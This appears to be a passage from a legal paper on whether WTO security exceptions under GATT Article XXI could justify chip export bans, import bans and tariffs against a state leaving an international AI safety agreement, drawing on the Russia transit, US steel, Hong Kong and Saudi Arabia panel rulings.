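The WTO panel in *Russia – Traffic in Transit* began with a dictionary definition of an emergency: a situation of danger or conflict that arises unexpectedly and requires urgent action. The panel then looked at the surrounding words. Heading (iii) refers to "war or other emergency", so war is one kind of emergency and the other kinds should resemble it in some way. Headings (i) and (ii) concern nuclear materials and military supplies. The panel reasoned that all these matters involve a state's defence and military interests, or its interest in maintaining law and public order, so an emergency must involve interests of the same type.

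On this basis, the panel said that an emergency generally means armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability "engulfing or surrounding a state". It observed that WTO members can expect political and economic conflicts with one another from time to time, some of them urgent or serious. These conflicts are not emergencies unless they give rise to defence, military or public-order interests. Two governments may stop speaking over farm subsidies, for example, without either fearing for its territory. The requirement narrows "heightened tension or crisis", which would otherwise cover a great many quarrels.

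The drafting record supports this definition. When the Dutch delegate asked in 1947 what the phrase meant, the American delegate gave the example of the years before the United States entered the Second World War, when it had put its imports and exports under rigid control because of the war in Europe. The example partly helps the participating states because it shows that a government can act before anyone attacks it, but a war was already under way when the United States imposed those controls.

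Heading (iii) also requires that a government's action be "taken in time of" the emergency, meaning during it. Russia's restrictions all qualified because it introduced them in November 2014, January 2016 and July 2016, and the evidence showed an emergency from March 2014 until at least the end of 2016. In a later dispute, USTR's *U.S. Integrated Executive Summary* argued that the phrase describes only the action, because governments "take" actions, not interests. On that reading, a government could act during an emergency to protect an unrelated security interest. The 2019 panel, by contrast, asked about interests arising from the emergency.

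### Ukraine's choice between two trade blocs

Ukraine belonged to a free trade area with Russia and several other former Soviet republics. It also took part in the early negotiations for the Eurasian Economic Union, a closer bloc led by Russia. After the change of government in Kyiv in February 2014, Ukraine decided not to join. Instead, it signed the political part of an association agreement with the European Union in March and the part that created a free trade area in June.

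Russia objected that Ukraine could not belong to free trade areas with both sides, because European goods might then enter Russia disguised as Ukrainian ones. The EU and Ukraine agreed to postpone the trade part of their agreement until the end of 2015 while they negotiated with Moscow, but the talks failed. On 1 January 2016 the EU and Ukraine began applying the trade part. That day Russia suspended its own free trade treaty with Ukraine, started charging ordinary duties on Ukrainian goods, banned many Ukrainian foods and imposed new limits on transit.

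Ukraine told the WTO panel that the 2016 restrictions were retaliation for its choice of the EU. The panel found that they were a direct or immediate response to the new free trade area, but called this "only a partial explanation". It considered that Ukraine's choice of bloc could not reasonably be separated from the change of government, the collapse in relations with Russia and the sanctions that followed.

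However, the panel relied on other evidence to decide whether there was an emergency. In March 2014 the UN General Assembly had passed a resolution on Ukraine's territorial integrity, by 100 votes to 11 with 58 abstentions. In December 2016 the Assembly condemned Russia's occupation of Crimea and referred to the Geneva Conventions, which apply to armed conflict. Several countries had also imposed sanctions on Russia. The panel thought it irrelevant who was responsible for the situation, so Russia could rely on the emergency even though much of the world blamed Russia for it.

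If Ukraine had chosen the EU and no conflict had followed, Russia would have lost a prospective partner and perhaps some trade. That is the kind of political and economic difference that the panel said was not enough to create an emergency. Country L's departure in version 1, where it keeps every safeguard, looks much like this. The participating states may resent it, perhaps with good reason, but their resentment does not make the departure an emergency.

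The ruling helps the participating states more in version 3, where L is in a military confrontation with one of them. Russia's restrictions fell within the exception even though a trade agreement had triggered them. The participating states might therefore admit that they were penalising L for leaving and still invoke the exception, as long as their measures had some plausible connection to the security interests at stake.

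### A worldwide glut of steel

In 2018 the United States added duties of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium. According to Third World Network's summary, it argued that there was global excess capacity, led by China, that cheap imports were displacing American steel, and that mills were running well below economically viable levels. It also argued that closures would leave the country with less capacity in a national emergency. China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye brought complaints. By then, Third World Network reports, the United States had exempted several countries it regarded as close to its own interests.

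The American argument about mills was really about preparing for a future emergency, but heading (iii) requires one that exists when the government acts. The United States presented the overcapacity crisis as such an emergency, according to *Some Questions after the WTO Panel Reports on the U.S. Section 232* (2022). The WTO panel in China's case did not accept this, and found that the duties broke the most-favoured-nation rule and exceeded the American bound tariffs, and that heading (iii) did not excuse them. Switzerland's case had the same outcome, according to the Swiss government's *US steel and aluminium duties* (2022).

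Overcapacity was a real problem, and a weak steel industry can affect a country's defence. But the United States was on normal terms with Switzerland and Norway, and it is difficult to see what crisis in those relations the duties addressed. The participating states would face the same difficulty if they argued that L's AI companies would undercut their own and leave them technologically dependent, because they would be describing an industrial problem with possible military consequences.

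*Some Questions after the WTO Panel Reports on the U.S. Section 232* also asks how the case would have gone if the United States had named a different emergency. The United States could perhaps have pointed to a wider military rivalry with China, but that argument would hardly have worked against Switzerland. The participating states would have a similar choice, since they need not claim that the withdrawal itself is the emergency. If their relations with L had already broken down over something else, they would do better to rely on that breakdown.

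### Hong Kong and the "near-breakdown" test

Hong Kong is a WTO member separate from China, and until 2020 the United States let importers label Hong Kong's products as made there. That July, after China imposed a national security law on the territory, the US president determined that Hong Kong was no longer autonomous enough to justify separate treatment and declared a national emergency. American customs then required the label "China". When Hong Kong complained, the United States argued that the loss of freedom and democracy there was an emergency in international relations.

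The WTO panel in this case compared the text of GATT in its three official languages. Where the English text has "emergency", the French and Spanish texts refer to grave international tension. The panel concluded that an emergency must be a situation of the utmost gravity, meaning a "breakdown or near-breakdown" in relations between states or other participants in international relations. It described a scale from friendly cooperation to complete rupture, with emergencies close to rupture. Most political tensions, even serious ones, are not severe enough to qualify.

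Under this approach, a panel looks at how badly relations have deteriorated and does not need to decide whether the accusations behind the quarrel are true. The views of the government invoking the exception and of other governments count as evidence but are not decisive. The further a situation is from war, the more the government has to explain. This test is looser than the 2019 definition in two respects. The panel expected an emergency normally to involve defence or military matters but did not require it. It also accepted that an emergency might arise among a wider group of states than the two members in the dispute.

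The United States had considerable evidence that other governments were worried. Twenty-one of them had signed a statement deploring attacks on press freedom in Hong Kong. Canada shared the American concerns, and the European Union told the panel that there were significant signs of an emergency. Some governments had suspended extradition treaties with Hong Kong or made it easier for its residents to emigrate.

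But the panel gave more weight to what had stayed the same. The United States and Hong Kong still had agreements on taxation, parcel delivery and air services. Trade continued largely as before apart from the labels and some export controls, and the United States charged the same duties on Hong Kong's goods. Congress had excluded import restrictions from a sanctions law it passed in 2020. Neither side had cut diplomatic ties, as Saudi Arabia had done with Qatar. The panel found no emergency. Semafor's *WTO rules US can't say Hong Kong products are made in China* reports that the United States said it would keep requiring the label.

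This reasoning makes a narrowly targeted penalty harder to defend. If the participating states stop selling chips to L but continue all other trade with it, L can cite that trade as proof that relations are functioning. A government that wanted to win such a case might therefore cut more ties than it needed to. Saudi Arabia's decision to sever relations with Qatar was part of the evidence for an emergency in that dispute. A panel could disregard a staged rupture, but it would find it difficult to distinguish one from a real rupture if it also declined to examine the causes of the quarrel.

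Because the Hong Kong report has not been adopted, a panel in L's case would probably begin with the 2019 definition, under which "heightened tension or crisis" may be enough. The Hong Kong panel's stricter wording could matter in a borderline case, but that panel thought both of the earlier emergencies would have met it.

### Three premises about a withdrawal

To argue that a withdrawal is an emergency, the participating states would have to show that it creates a grave risk, that the risk affects defence or public order, and that it has led to a crisis between states. The result of this test differs across the three versions of L's case.

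| Premise | Version 1: L keeps every safeguard | Version 2: L trains AI above the limit | Version 3: L does the same during a military confrontation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving creates a grave risk | Weak | Arguable | Arguable, but hardly needed |
| The risk affects defence or public order | Weak | Likely, if the risk is real | Met by the confrontation |
| There is a crisis between states | No | Depends on how governments react | Yes |

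**Grave risk.** In version 1, the participating states could argue that they have lost a legal guarantee. L admits inspectors today but could send them home next month, and other states might follow L out of the agreement, as Scher and colleagues fear. These worries are reasonable, but they concern what might happen later, whereas the 2019 panel asked what situation existed when Russia acted.

Version 2 at least involves a specific event, a training run of 10²⁵ operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than this amount of computation. But the Act lets companies sell such a model if they assess its risks and report serious incidents. L would ask why a training run that European companies may carry out under supervision becomes an emergency when L carries it out.

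The best reply is that training methods keep improving, so the same amount of computation could produce a far more capable system than it did a few years earlier, and that L might be working without supervision. Both points are fair, but to persuade a panel, the participating states would need evidence about the actual system, and they might have very little if L had sent the inspectors home. L's refusal to allow inspections would be suspicious, but L would no longer be obliged to allow them after leaving the agreement.

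The premise that the situation concerns defence or public order is easier to establish. An AI system that could disable a power grid or design a weapon would plainly concern another state's defence, and a system that nobody could control might threaten people everywhere, including in L. The premise would fail if the participating states mainly feared losing business to L's companies, because they would then be in the same position as the United States in the steel cases. In version 1, L has not trained a dangerous system, so any threat to defence remains hypothetical.

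**A crisis between states.** The argument for version 1 fails here. L still trades with the participating states and admits their inspectors, so it is cooperating with them on the subject of the dispute. That is stronger evidence of working relations than the parcel deliveries and tax agreements in the Hong Kong case. L also gave twelve months' notice and waited out the full period, so it is hard to call the exit unexpected, although a foreseen crisis can still be a crisis.

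If the AI agreement had a withdrawal clause like the one in Scher and colleagues' draft, L would have had to declare in its notice that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. The participating states might present that declaration as an admission that a crisis existed, but a panel would probably give it little weight. The events might have nothing to do with the participating states, and the panel would be more interested in how governments behaved after the notice than in the wording L used to satisfy the treaty.

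In version 2 the result depends on how other governments respond. If they protest and then carry on much as before, the case resembles Hong Kong's. If dozens of them impose sanctions, the General Assembly condemns L and several states close their embassies, a panel could well find heightened tension or crisis. The same training run might justify penalties in one case and not in the other, because heading (iii) of Article XXI concerns relations between states rather than the danger of a technology.

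Version 3 does not depend on a theory about AI, because a military confrontation meets the definition even if it began over fishing grounds or a disputed border. It is less clear whether every participating state can rely on the confrontation when only one of them is confronting L. The Hong Kong panel said that a war between two countries could create an emergency for others, and it cited the American position before 1941. A neighbour or military ally of the threatened state would have a good claim, but a distant participating state that still had friendly relations with L would find its claim much harder to justify.

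### Climate change and other slow dangers

Some lawyers have suggested defending carbon tariffs under Article XXI by arguing that climate change is an emergency in international relations. The argument is appealing because climate change could flood territory, displace large populations and contribute to wars, and because both the UK House of Commons and the European Parliament declared a climate emergency in 2019. No WTO panel has ruled on it. The EU has presented its carbon charge on imports as an environmental measure.

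Its main weakness is that a danger can be enormous without bringing relations between states close to collapse. Governments argue bitterly about emissions, but they meet every year to negotiate and keep trading throughout. The WTO panel in the Hong Kong case listed environmental tensions among the ordinary pressures of the modern world, which states mostly manage within their existing legal arrangements. It warned that if tensions of any magnitude counted, Article XXI would no longer be an exception for the gravest circumstances. The panel was not ruling on climate policy, but its remark does not help the case for bringing climate change under heading (iii).

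L's withdrawal can be compared with that of the United States, which left the Paris Agreement on climate change in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. Other governments criticised the withdrawals, and some of them regard climate change as a threat to human survival, but they did not respond with security tariffs on American goods. They may have held back more because of American power than because of any view of the law, so the case is limited evidence about what Article XXI means. It does show that a major state can leave an agreement about a global danger while its relations with the remaining parties continue.

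An emergency may be easier to show for AI than for climate change. Greenhouse gases come from every country and accumulate over decades, so it is hard to say that one state's emissions in one year created an emergency. An AI training run takes place in identifiable data centres and has a start date, and if it produced a dangerous system, the harm might follow within weeks. The participating states could therefore say more precisely what had changed and why they had to act quickly.

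A danger's global reach should not disqualify it either, because heading (iii) refers to international relations in general. An emergency can also last for years, as the one between Russia and Ukraine had lasted more than two and a half years by the end of 2016. A slow build-up is more of an obstacle, because "emergency" implies a need for urgent action. If L's capabilities grew a little each year while diplomacy went on as usual, the participating states would struggle to say when the emergency had begun. They would have a better case after a sudden change, such as the discovery of a secret data centre followed by threats and sanctions.

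A chip ban works best before a state has trained a dangerous system. Under heading (iii), however, the ban is easiest to defend once relations are in crisis, and by then L may already have the chips it needs.

### Declaring an emergency in the agreement itself

States drafting an AI agreement might try to avoid these arguments by adding a clause stating that any withdrawal "constitutes an emergency in international relations". Although L would have accepted the clause when it joined, it would be unlikely to bind a WTO panel, which interprets GATT and must decide for itself whether the circumstances in heading (iii) exist. Whether L could have waived its right to complain is a separate question about consent.

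A government's own declaration of an emergency may count for little with a WTO panel. In the Hong Kong case, the American president had formally declared a national emergency and called the situation an unusual and extraordinary threat. The panel considered his order along with the other evidence and still found no emergency in international relations, because relations had not deteriorated far enough. A declaration by sixty governments would carry more weight than one by a single president, especially if governments outside the agreement joined in, but the panel would still have to decide for itself whether an emergency existed.

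A clause written years before L left would be particularly weak evidence, because its drafters couldn't have known whether L would keep its safeguards or train something dangerous. L's signature would carry some weight, since it shows that L once agreed that leaving was serious. But agreeing in advance to call an event an emergency doesn't make relations break down when it happens.

More practically, the agreement could help by producing evidence. It could require inspectors to record the state of L's data centres on the day L left, set out in advance which capabilities the parties considered dangerous and why, and have independent experts report on any later training run. In the transit case, the WTO panel could rely on UN resolutions about Ukraine's territory and human rights in Crimea. Because those resolutions did not deal with Russia's trade measures, they were hard to dismiss as arguments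 made for the trade case. Findings that inspectors made before anyone proposed a tariff would be credible for a similar reason. The participating states would still have to connect those findings to an actual crisis in their relations with L.

### When the emergency begins and ends

The words "taken in time of" would also affect automatic penalties. Suppose the AI agreement imposes the 25-point tariff on the day a withdrawal takes effect. L leaves on 1 January and keeps all its safeguards, but its exports face the tariff from that day. On 1 June a military confrontation begins. Under the 2019 panel's reading, a government must act during the emergency, so the participating states acted five months too early. They could repeal the tariff in June and impose a new one, or perhaps formally decide to continue it. Either step would give them a stronger argument than leaving the January measure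 in place, but would not excuse the duties importers had paid before then.

It is less clear what happens to trade measures when an emergency ends. In the transit case, the WTO panel found that an emergency had existed since 2014, and Russia said that it was still going on. Russia had also renewed the import bans behind some of its transit restrictions several times. The panel did not have to decide what would end the emergency, or whether Russia would then have to lift its restrictions. A future panel would probably treat each renewal of a measure, and perhaps its continued enforcement, as action that needs a current emergency. One could argue instead from the word "taken" that a measure remains lawful if the government adopted it during an emergency, but a ten-day crisis could then justify a tariff for thirty years, which is hard to reconcile with an exception for emergencies.

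In version 3, L and its opponent might sign a ceasefire, reopen their embassies and resume normal trade while L's AI system kept running. The participating states might think the danger was as great as ever, but L would say that the emergency had ended with the confrontation. L would have the better argument under the panels' definitions, unless the AI system had become the subject of a new crisis. If the participating states wanted to keep the agreement's chip ban until L rejoined, they would therefore need another legal basis for it once relations had recovered.

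## The security interest a state must name and how its measure must serve it

If a WTO panel accepts that there is an emergency between Country L and the participating states, those states must then name the essential security interest they are protecting and show that each penalty is plausibly connected to it. Panels have been lenient at this stage. Russia met the standard while saying very little, but Saudi Arabia met it for only one of two measures against a Qatari broadcaster.

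### What counts as an essential security interest

In the transit case, the WTO panel read "essential security interests" as narrower than security interests in general. The term covers a state's most basic functions, which are to protect its territory and people from external threats and to maintain law and public order at home. The panel expected these interests to vary with a state's situation and the threats it perceives, so it left members largely free to define their own.

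Good faith limits that freedom. Under the Vienna Convention, states must interpret and perform their treaties in good faith, and the panel held that a member may not use Article XXI to get around its trade obligations. The member must describe its security interest well enough to show that it is genuine and not a disguised trade interest.

The further an emergency lies from armed conflict or a breakdown of public order, the less obvious the state's security interest is, and the more specifically the state must describe it. Russia never said outright which interests it was protecting, and only hinted at unrest, refugees and a loss of control near its border. The panel found this "minimally satisfactory" because the emergency was so close to war.

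In version 3, where L is in a military confrontation with a participating state, the participating states would probably need to say little more than that they were defending their territory. In version 2, where L has only trained AI above the limit, a phrase such as "global AI safety" might well be too vague. They would do better to say that L's next training run could produce a system able to disable power grids, and to explain why they thought L might use it or lose control of it.

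### The plausibility test

Good faith also applies to the connection between the interest and the measure. The panel asked whether Russia's restrictions were so remote from or unrelated to the emergency that Russia could not plausibly have adopted them to protect its essential security interests. Under this plausibility test, a government does not have to prove that its measure works or that a milder one would fail, though it might have to under the necessity test in Article XX.

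Ukraine argued for closer review, citing an arbitration over European banana imports in which the arbitrators had reviewed a choice that WTO rules base on what a party "considers" to be the case. The panel replied that those rules also set principles for the party to follow, whereas Article XXI(b) sets none. Once a measure passes the plausibility test, the government alone decides whether it is necessary.

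The panel applied the test in only a few paragraphs. Russia's 2016 rules kept Ukrainian cargo from crossing the shared border directly, and the conflict had made that border insecure. The 2014 transit bans were less directly connected to the conflict. Russia had responded to foreign sanctions by banning many foods from the countries that imposed them, and the transit bans were meant to prevent evasion of those food bans. The panel accepted both sets of measures, even though some trade still crossed parts of the border. A measure can therefore pass even if it serves the security interest fairly indirectly.

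### Saudi Arabia's measures against a Qatari broadcaster

A year later, in *Saudi Arabia* (2020), another panel applied the same test to a dispute over television piracy. The case fell under the TRIPS Agreement, the WTO's treaty on intellectual property, which has a security exception worded like GATT's.

The case arose from a dispute over the Riyadh Agreements, security agreements of 2013 and 2014 in which Saudi Arabia, Qatar and other Gulf states promised not to interfere in one another's affairs or support groups such as the Muslim Brotherhood. Saudi Arabia later accused Qatar of breaking these promises. In February 2017 Qatar's foreign minister wrote to the other Gulf states asking them to agree to end the arrangement because events had overtaken it. Saudi Arabia took the letter as repudiating Qatar's obligations, though Qatar denied that it could reasonably be read that way. On 5 June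 2017 Saudi Arabia cut all relations with Qatar, closed its ports to it and gave Qatari residents and visitors 14 days to leave.

The Qatari company beIN held exclusive rights to broadcast many major sports competitions in Saudi Arabia. In August 2017 a pirate service called beoutQ began streaming beIN's channels under its own logo, and Saudi shops soon sold its set-top boxes. beIN could not find a Saudi lawyer to bring a case, because "anti-sympathy" measures exposed lawyers to legal risk if they helped Qataris. The Saudi authorities did not prosecute beoutQ either. The panel found that Saudi Arabia had breached TRIPS in both respects and then considered its security defence.

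Saudi Arabia said it was protecting itself from terrorism and extremism. Qatar called this vague, but the panel accepted it. The panel explained that a government's description of its interest mainly allows a panel to compare the measure with that interest, and that a panel is not well placed to judge which interests are essential. The two countries were not in armed conflict, so the ruling suggests that a short description can be enough even when the situation is some way short of war.

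The obstacles to hiring a lawyer passed the plausibility test because Saudi Arabia had decided to end all contact between its people and Qataris and had barred Qataris from the country, so it might plausibly keep them out of its courts too. Saudi media had also announced the anti-sympathy measures on 6 June, the day after the break in relations.

Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute the pirate broadcaster beoutQ did not pass the panel's security test. Saudi prosecutors could have charged the pirates without dealing with beIN or any other Qatari, so not charging them did nothing to end contact with Qatar. It also hurt companies outside the dispute. FIFA, UEFA, the Premier League and BBC Studios were among those that had complained about the piracy or sent evidence of it. Brazil told the panel it could not see how tolerating a pirate that broadcast other countries' copyrighted material could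 protect any state's security.

The United Arab Emirates, which had also broken with Qatar, argued that the panel should judge the break in relations as a whole rather than measure by measure. Brazil and the European Union disagreed. Canada suggested looking at the overall policy but still requiring a sufficient link for each measure. The panel similarly tested the two measures separately, using the policy of ending contact as the possible link between each measure and Saudi security. A drawback of this approach is that the more sweeping a government's declared policy is, the more measures will seem to fit it.

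Saudi Arabia appealed in July 2020. Qatar proposed arbitration in place of the blocked appeal, in a letter that *Ad Hoc Appeal Arbitration under DSU Article 25* (2020) reproduces. Gulf leaders then settled the wider dispute at a summit in AlUla, and Saudi Arabia withdrew its appeal, as Egypt Independent reports. The WTO's *Annual Report 2023* (2023) records that Qatar agreed in April 2022 to end the case without seeking adoption of the panel report.

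### Economic motives and the choice of measure

Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen (2021), in *Separating the Political from the Economic*, argue that the transit panel overlooked Russia's economic motives. One of the 2016 bans covered goods on which Russia's customs union charged import duty, while duty-free goods could still travel through Belarus. Russia therefore stopped ordinary oil and gas pipes but not those with a heavy concrete shell, and passenger railway carriages with a top speed of 140 to 250 km/h but not faster ones. Ukraine's exports to Kazakhstan fell from $2.1 billion in 2013 to about $400 million in 2016 and did not recover in 2017, although its exports to most other markets did.

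They think the restrictions look like the retaliation Ukraine had alleged, because a government worried about security would have banned all the goods or used security grounds to choose which ones to ban.

The pipes and carriages are good evidence that Russia had more than security in mind. The argument for a complete ban is less convincing, because a government may sensibly want to do less than it could, and panels that treated restraint as suspicious would encourage embargoes. Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen also accept that the panel's light review fits the design of Article XXI, so their criticism is partly of the treaty itself.

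Pinchis-Paulsen, Saggi and Mavroidis propose that panels review how a government acts as well as when it acts. The government would first have to state its exact aim, because "national security" can cover different aims. If a country wants to make more chips at home, it can subsidize its factories without raising prices for buyers. If it fears depending on foreign chips, a tariff is better because it also discourages imports. The panel would then check that the measure was rationally connected to the stated aim and contributed to it, perhaps requiring that the contribution be significant.

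A panel could adopt part of this proposal without changing the treaty, because the panel in the Saudi case already looked for a "rational or logical connection" between Saudi Arabia's failure to punish piracy and its break with Qatar. A requirement that a measure contribute significantly to the security interest would be harder to reconcile with the words "which it considers necessary", since a government may think a small contribution worth having.

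### The three penalties against Country L

The chip export ban should pass easily. L needs advanced chips to train larger systems, and the participating states fear what those systems could do. A ban would slow L down even if it already has data centres, because chips go out of date quickly, as Belfield points out, and L would need new ones to expand. The ban would probably also pass the closer review that Pinchis-Paulsen, Saggi and Mavroidis propose. They observe that an export ban on a component might shut down a foreign industry that relies on importing it, while a tariff on the industry's finished goods would leave it free to sell elsewhere.

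The participating states could defend the product import ban by arguing that AI from L might contain a hidden function that L's government could trigger in a crisis, and that refusing the goods would deprive L's AI companies of income. The first argument is strong for the control system of a power station but weak for a washing machine whose small model adjusts the spin cycle. The second applies to both products. A panel would probably accept the ban as a whole, although a narrower list of products would be safer.

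The general tariff is much harder to defend, because a duty on L's textiles has no direct effect on AI. The participating states could argue that it reduces the money L can spend on training. Suppose L sells them $400 million of textiles a year and the tariff halves those sales. If L's government would have collected a fifth of the lost $200 million in tax, it loses $40 million, which is very little when a large data centre can cost billions. The loss across all of L's exports would be far greater, so the argument works better for the tariff as a whole than for the duty on any single product. The participating states could also argue that exporters who are losing money will press L's government to accept safeguards again.

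The transit ruling supports these arguments more than one might expect. Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen list sweet biscuits and wallpaper among Ukraine's main exports to Kazakhstan. Both carried import duty, so Russia's ban covered them, and the panel never asked how these goods threatened Russia. In version 3, a panel might be as lenient about textiles, since states in a military confrontation often try to weaken each other's economies. The transit panel did not say whether weakening an opponent's economy counts as protection, but it upheld measures that had this effect.

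In version 2 the tariff is more doubtful. The participating states would have to describe their interest more specifically, and the more they said about one dangerous AI system, the less related to it a duty on shirts would seem. They also could not rely on Saudi Arabia's argument about ending contact, because a tariff lets trade continue and brings in revenue. If their own textile makers had lobbied for the duty, L would have good evidence of protectionism.

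### Protection from L and deterrence of others

A penalty has a protective purpose if it is meant to reduce the danger from L, whether by denying L chips or by pressing it to restore its safeguards. It has a deterrent purpose if it is meant to discourage other states from following L out of the agreement. One measure can serve both purposes, but its design often shows which mattered more.

| Feature | Suggests protection | Suggests deterrence |
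|---|---|---|
| What triggers the measure | L trains a dangerous system or expels inspectors | Any state leaves the agreement |
| What it covers | Chips and AI products | All of L's exports |
| What ends it | L restores its safeguards, inside or outside the agreement | L rejoins, or a fixed term runs out |

If the AI agreement imposed a 25-point tariff on every departing state until it rejoined, the tariff would look like a deterrent in all three respects. The participating states would have to argue that deterrence is an essential security interest, or at least a way of protecting one.

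States that use trade measures to deter others from leaving the AI agreement would have a reasonable case that they are protecting a security interest. Governments have long protected their people by discouraging dangerous acts in advance, and military alliances depend on this. If the agreement is what keeps many states from building uncontrollable AI systems, its collapse could threaten the population of every participating state. WTO members also have wide freedom to define their security interests.

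L could reply that the interest must arise from the emergency. If the participating states are in a crisis with L, the risk that some other state will leave in five years is a different problem, and taxing L's textiles addresses that problem only by making an example of L. L could add that the argument has no obvious limit, because the parties to any treaty could say that their security depended on it and that they had to punish whoever left. That would add a condition to GATT that a member keeps its trade rights only while it stays in other treaties.

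L's reply is stronger if the tariff's only purpose is deterrence. The tariff would be the same whether L had trained a dangerous system or kept every safeguard, so it would be hard to present as a response to danger from L. The participating states have a better argument if L's conduct has caused the crisis and other states are visibly preparing to copy L. The spread of dangerous systems would then be part of the same emergency, and a penalty that discouraged it could plausibly protect people.

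For this reason, the participating states should name the protection of their populations as the interest and present deterrence as one means of achieving it. Saudi Arabia took a similar approach. It accused Qatar of repudiating the Riyadh Agreements, but it named protection from terrorism and extremism as its interest, not the survival of those agreements. A panel would probably not object if the participating states also hoped to discourage others from leaving, since the transit panel did not require security to be Russia's only motive. However, L would quote any minister who had said that the tariff was meant to punish states for leaving.

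### Third states that keep trading with L

A ban on chips for L would achieve little if L could buy them through another country. *Secondary Sanctions under General and Security Exceptions* (Vidigal and Challet, 2025) discusses measures against companies and people in third countries that do business with the target of a sanction. Since 2023, the European Union has been able to ban exports of sensitive goods to countries that systematically fail to stop their re-export to Russia. By February 2024, it had applied its sanctions to companies in seven third countries, including China, India and Türkiye. Vidigal and Challet argue that the main legal question is the link between the sanction, the goods or services it affects and the situation that prompted it.

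If a third state resells chips to L, restricting sales to that state is closely linked to the security interest. The participating states could stop supplying it, or limit its purchases to what its own industry needs, for the same reason they refuse to supply L. The transit ruling supports such restrictions, because the panel accepted Russia's 2014 bans as a way of stopping others from evading an earlier ban. The same reasoning would apply if the third state kept the chips but let L's companies train AI on them.

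A penalty on a third state for buying L's textiles would be much harder to defend. The participating states would have to argue that the purchases give L money, that L spends some of it on AI, and that a threat to the third state's own exports will make it stop buying. Each step is possible, but together they make the penalty look remote from the danger. Saudi Arabia's policy would be a poor model because it was ending its own contact with Qatar, not penalising a third state such as Brazil for trading with Qatar.

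The product import ban could also block a third state's machines if they contain AI from L. If the participating states fear a hidden function, the place of assembly makes no difference, so the measure remains plausible. If they only want to deprive L of income, they would be turning away a $1 million machine to deny L a licence fee of perhaps $1,000. The ruling in the Saudi piracy case does not protect every outsider from such losses. A panel upheld Russia's transit limits even though they also hurt buyers in Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic. Harm to outsiders counted against Saudi Arabia because nothing about its break with Qatar explained it.

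### What a government may keep secret

The participating states could withhold their evidence about L under Article XXI(a) if it came mainly from intelligence. Russia relied on this paragraph when it refused to explain its measures further, and Ukraine replied that secrecy could not relieve Russia of its duty to prove its defence. The panel had enough evidence from public facts, so it did not settle the point.

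Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen think a government should supply some evidence, or at least explain why it is withholding the evidence and still make its legal arguments. They cite Isabelle Van Damme, who warns that a complainant could not properly defend its rights if the other government could meet its burden of proof just by invoking secrecy. Michael Hahn argued in 1991 that a panel should try hard to obtain the facts, and that a government which still refuses could lose the protection of Article XXI. This seems fair as a last resort, because Article XXI(a) lets a member withhold secrets but does not require a panel to assume they would have helped that member.

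Secrecy would be a bigger problem for the participating states in version 2 than in version 3, because they would have less public evidence and would have to describe their interest more specifically. They could publish a declassified assessment of what L's AI system could do and how sure they were, without revealing how they had found out. Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen also suggest that WTO members explore procedures for bringing in outside security experts. These experts could perhaps examine sensitive evidence and report their conclusions to the panel, though L would object to any finding based on evidence it had not seen.

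## Export bans on AI chips as controls on military supplies

The participating states might be able to justify the chip export ban without an emergency. Heading (ii) of Article XXI(b) lets a WTO member restrict trade in arms and military supplies, in peacetime as well as in war. The states could therefore try to rely on it even in version 1, where Country L keeps every safeguard and has normal relations with them. But heading (ii) concerns supplies for armies, and L's civilian companies and universities want AI chips too. An AI agreement aims to prevent dangerous AI whoever trains it, which is a broader purpose than restricting military supplies.

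Jaffe (2026), in *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, found that no WTO panel had yet interpreted heading (ii). The closest thing to guidance is the Hong Kong panel's remark that headings (i) and (ii) describe areas of action and, unlike heading (iii), do not require a situation of particular gravity. Jaffe infers that the test under heading (ii) would be less searching. That is probably true of the political situation, but heading (ii) has its own conditions about the goods and where they are going. The participating states would still have to name an essential security interest and pass the plausibility test.

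### What heading (ii) covers

Heading (ii) covers action "relating to the traffic in arms, ammunition and implements of war". It also covers trade in other goods that is "carried on directly or indirectly for the purpose of supplying a military establishment" (the supply clause).

**Implements of war.** Ikeda (2021), in *A Proposed Interpretation of GATT Article XXI (b) (ii)*, takes "implements of war" to mean things designed or mainly used for war. A chip built to military specifications would qualify, while a powerful commercial chip would have to meet the supply clause. Svetlicinii and Su (2024), in *The Unsettled Governance of the Dual-Use Items under Article XXI(b)(ii) GATT*, find no such distinction between chips in the text, but also expect the supply clause to govern most dual-use goods. The European Commission's *Open Public Consultation and Call for Evidence* describes dual-use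 items as goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. AI chips fit that description, since the same chip can train a translation model or a targeting system.

Ikeda draws on the case law on Article XX to argue that a measure "relates to" military trade if it aims primarily at preventing or promoting that trade. A panel would judge the aim from the measure's design and structure, not just from what the government says in court. In a 2014 case about China's limits on rare-earth exports, the Appellate Body held that a measure that serves its aim only incidentally does not qualify. The government does not have to show that the measure worked.

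**Traffic** in the supply clause means trade, and the French text uses *commerce*. A panel therefore has to look at sales, not just at what a product could do. In 1947, members of the American delegation understood an early version of the clause to cover only specific shipments whose end purpose was to supply the military.

**"For the purpose of."** A sale of American cotton is not military just because the cotton may end up in some army's uniforms. According to Ikeda, the traders must know, at least to some extent, that they are supplying a military. Few buyers will admit this, so Ikeda would let a government infer it from the circumstances. For example, if the buyer is a wholesaler that often supplies military sites, both sides can expect the goods to go to one.

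Svetlicinii and Su read "military establishment" as covering more than combat troops. In July 1947 the United States merged its armed services into a "National Military Establishment", which included boards for munitions and research. The French text refers more narrowly to armed forces. This difference might determine whether a defence ministry's own research centre is covered, but an ordinary university would be outside both versions.

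The words "directly or indirectly" go back to an Australian complaint. In 1938 Australia had banned iron ore exports to Japan because it believed the ore would serve military purposes. The ore would have gone first to ordinary smelters, and Australia worried that the 1947 draft would not cover such a ban. It proposed an exception for export bans that a member considered necessary to its "long term plans for defence or security". The American delegate objected that this would let a country restrict "almost anything in the world", and Canada agreed. The United States offered to add "directly or indirectly" instead, although its own delegation had voted down the same words earlier that year for fear of abuse. The American delegate explained that the clause would cover a sale if the exporting country was satisfied that the sale's purpose was to supply a military establishment, "immediately or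 ultimately".

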